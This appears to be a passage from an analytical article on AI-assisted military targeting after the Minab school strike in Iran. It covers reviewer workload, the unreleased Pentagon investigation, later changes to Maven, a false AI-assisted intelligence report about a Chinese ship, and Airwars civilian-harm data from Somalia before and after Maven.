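The cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, though its members wouldn't necessarily have looked at every target. If each target took one person two hours to review, the staff would need about 167 reviewers. Requiring two people to check each target independently would double that number.

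These figures don't show how long anyone spent on Minab, because real reviewers can do some of the work in advance. Fourteen minutes is long enough to open a recent satellite image and notice a playground, but not to trace where each piece of intelligence came from or phone an analyst who once worked on the site. An army that can't give its reviewers more time can at least decide which check they should do first, and looking at a recent image from outside the targeting database would be a good choice.

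A faster pace also lets more mistakes through, even if reviewers catch the same share of them. Suppose 1 per cent of recommended targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those. On average, they would let through one wrongful strike every five days at 100 targets a day, and two every day at 1,000. To return to the lower rate, they would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors while working faster.

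Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials similarly told O'Connor that, in the case of Iran, the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do and the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

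### What the Pentagon hasn't published

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The military began a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September the Pentagon still hadn't released the report, though officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months.

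That month the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

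Without the Pentagon's report, we can't tell how the reviewers contributed. The site may have entered Maven as an approved target years before the war, or the software may have moved it up the list that week. The person who approved the strike may have seen a picture of the playground and missed it, or may have seen only a name and coordinates. Amnesty International USA notes that even Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how its software had been used to select targets in Iran. These details matter for accountability and prevention. More time would help a reviewer who had the picture, but one who had only coordinates would need different information.

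The report could also show what happened to the other targets that day, which coverage of Minab has rarely addressed. Human approval prevented many wrongful strikes if reviewers removed 50 schools and clinics from the list and missed one, but it was close to a formality if they removed none. The public evidence is consistent with both possibilities.

### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

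These changes address the right problem. A program can compare thousands of old entries with new pictures, which no team of ten could do in a day. Public sources might also have revealed the school even though the main database didn't. Under the changes, the machine checks records that people wrote and failed to correct, which reverses the usual idea of human oversight.

But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a school, somebody has to read the warning, decide it is right and update the record, or the same false entry may turn up in the next plan. The upgrade may make staff more dependent on the system. Those who expected Maven to flag stale data in February were wrong about what it could do. They now have better reason to expect it, so they may check unflagged targets less carefully.

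To measure this, the Pentagon could give the upgraded system a list that mixes genuine military sites with sites whose use is known to have changed, and count how many it flags correctly. It could then give analysts the same list, with and without the warnings. No public report gives such figures. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

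### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Someone discovered that an analyst's AI-assisted report about the ship's cargo was "entirely false", but only after aircraft had taken off.

Keating notes that it isn't known how the analyst used AI, or who or what revealed the error. The AI might have invented a detail, or it might have accurately summarised a bad source. It also isn't known what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. The evidence is therefore insufficient to support Keating's description of the incident as a textbook example of automation bias. Judging whether the analyst relied too heavily on the AI would require knowing what output he received and how easily he could have checked it.

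The incident is still one of the few public examples of people stopping an AI-assisted operation. It was arguably not a success for human approval, since the people who sent the aircraft had presumably accepted the report. It helped that boarding a ship takes time. Aircraft can turn back, and a boarding party can look in the hold before anyone dies. If the plan had been to sink the ship with a missile, the correction might have come too late.

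The mistake also began well before anyone chose a target. Unlike officers using Maven, who know they are looking at software, an officer reading an analyst's report may not know that AI helped write it, and so has no reason to be especially suspicious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to explain where their information came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its origins. Requiring reports to state which claims came from AI, and from what sources, might reveal those origins in a way that requiring human approval of every attack would not.

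### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less common. Airwars tried to find out by comparing two periods in Somalia, where it has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi's study of November 2026 compares the two years before that with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

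| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

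The increase in harm per strike is much less certain than the increase in strikes. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 to about 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. A single strike that kills many people can also shift the average number of deaths considerably.

Even a clear increase wouldn't show that Maven was responsible, because the rules changed in the same year. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017. Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike wouldn't harm civilians. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have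 increased the number of strikes, the harm from each strike or both.

Maven could have had the same effects. One of its aims is to find more targets faster, and Bot Mutiny cites Manson's report that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain. But Shabibi doesn't say the figure applies to Somalia, and the models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The program's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that the military was less careful there, whether or not it used AI.

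The study can't separate these causes and doesn't claim to. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Maven may have contributed to nearly all of the 153 later strikes or only a few. The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a title that gives the order of events accurately but is easy to read as a claim about cause. Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who say it did, such as the Palantir spokesperson who called the company's technology critical to protecting civilians. But the figures can't rule out that more civilians would have died under the looser rules without Maven.

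A better comparison would cover only the period after the rules changed. Trump made the designation in March 2017, so it already applied for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period. Comparing those months with the first months after Maven arrived would hold the formal designation constant, although there would be even fewer strikes to count and commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom. Researchers could also study a country where the rules loosened but Maven wasn't in use. If deaths per strike rose there too, the rules would be the more likely explanation.

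The Pentagon could do much better than either with its own records. It knows which strikes used Maven, who approved them and under which rules, and it should know which proposed targets officers rejected. It could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. It could also have independent investigators check a random sample of both approved and rejected targets without knowing which involved AI. The rejected targets would be the most informative, because they would show whether officers who refused a strike were usually right.
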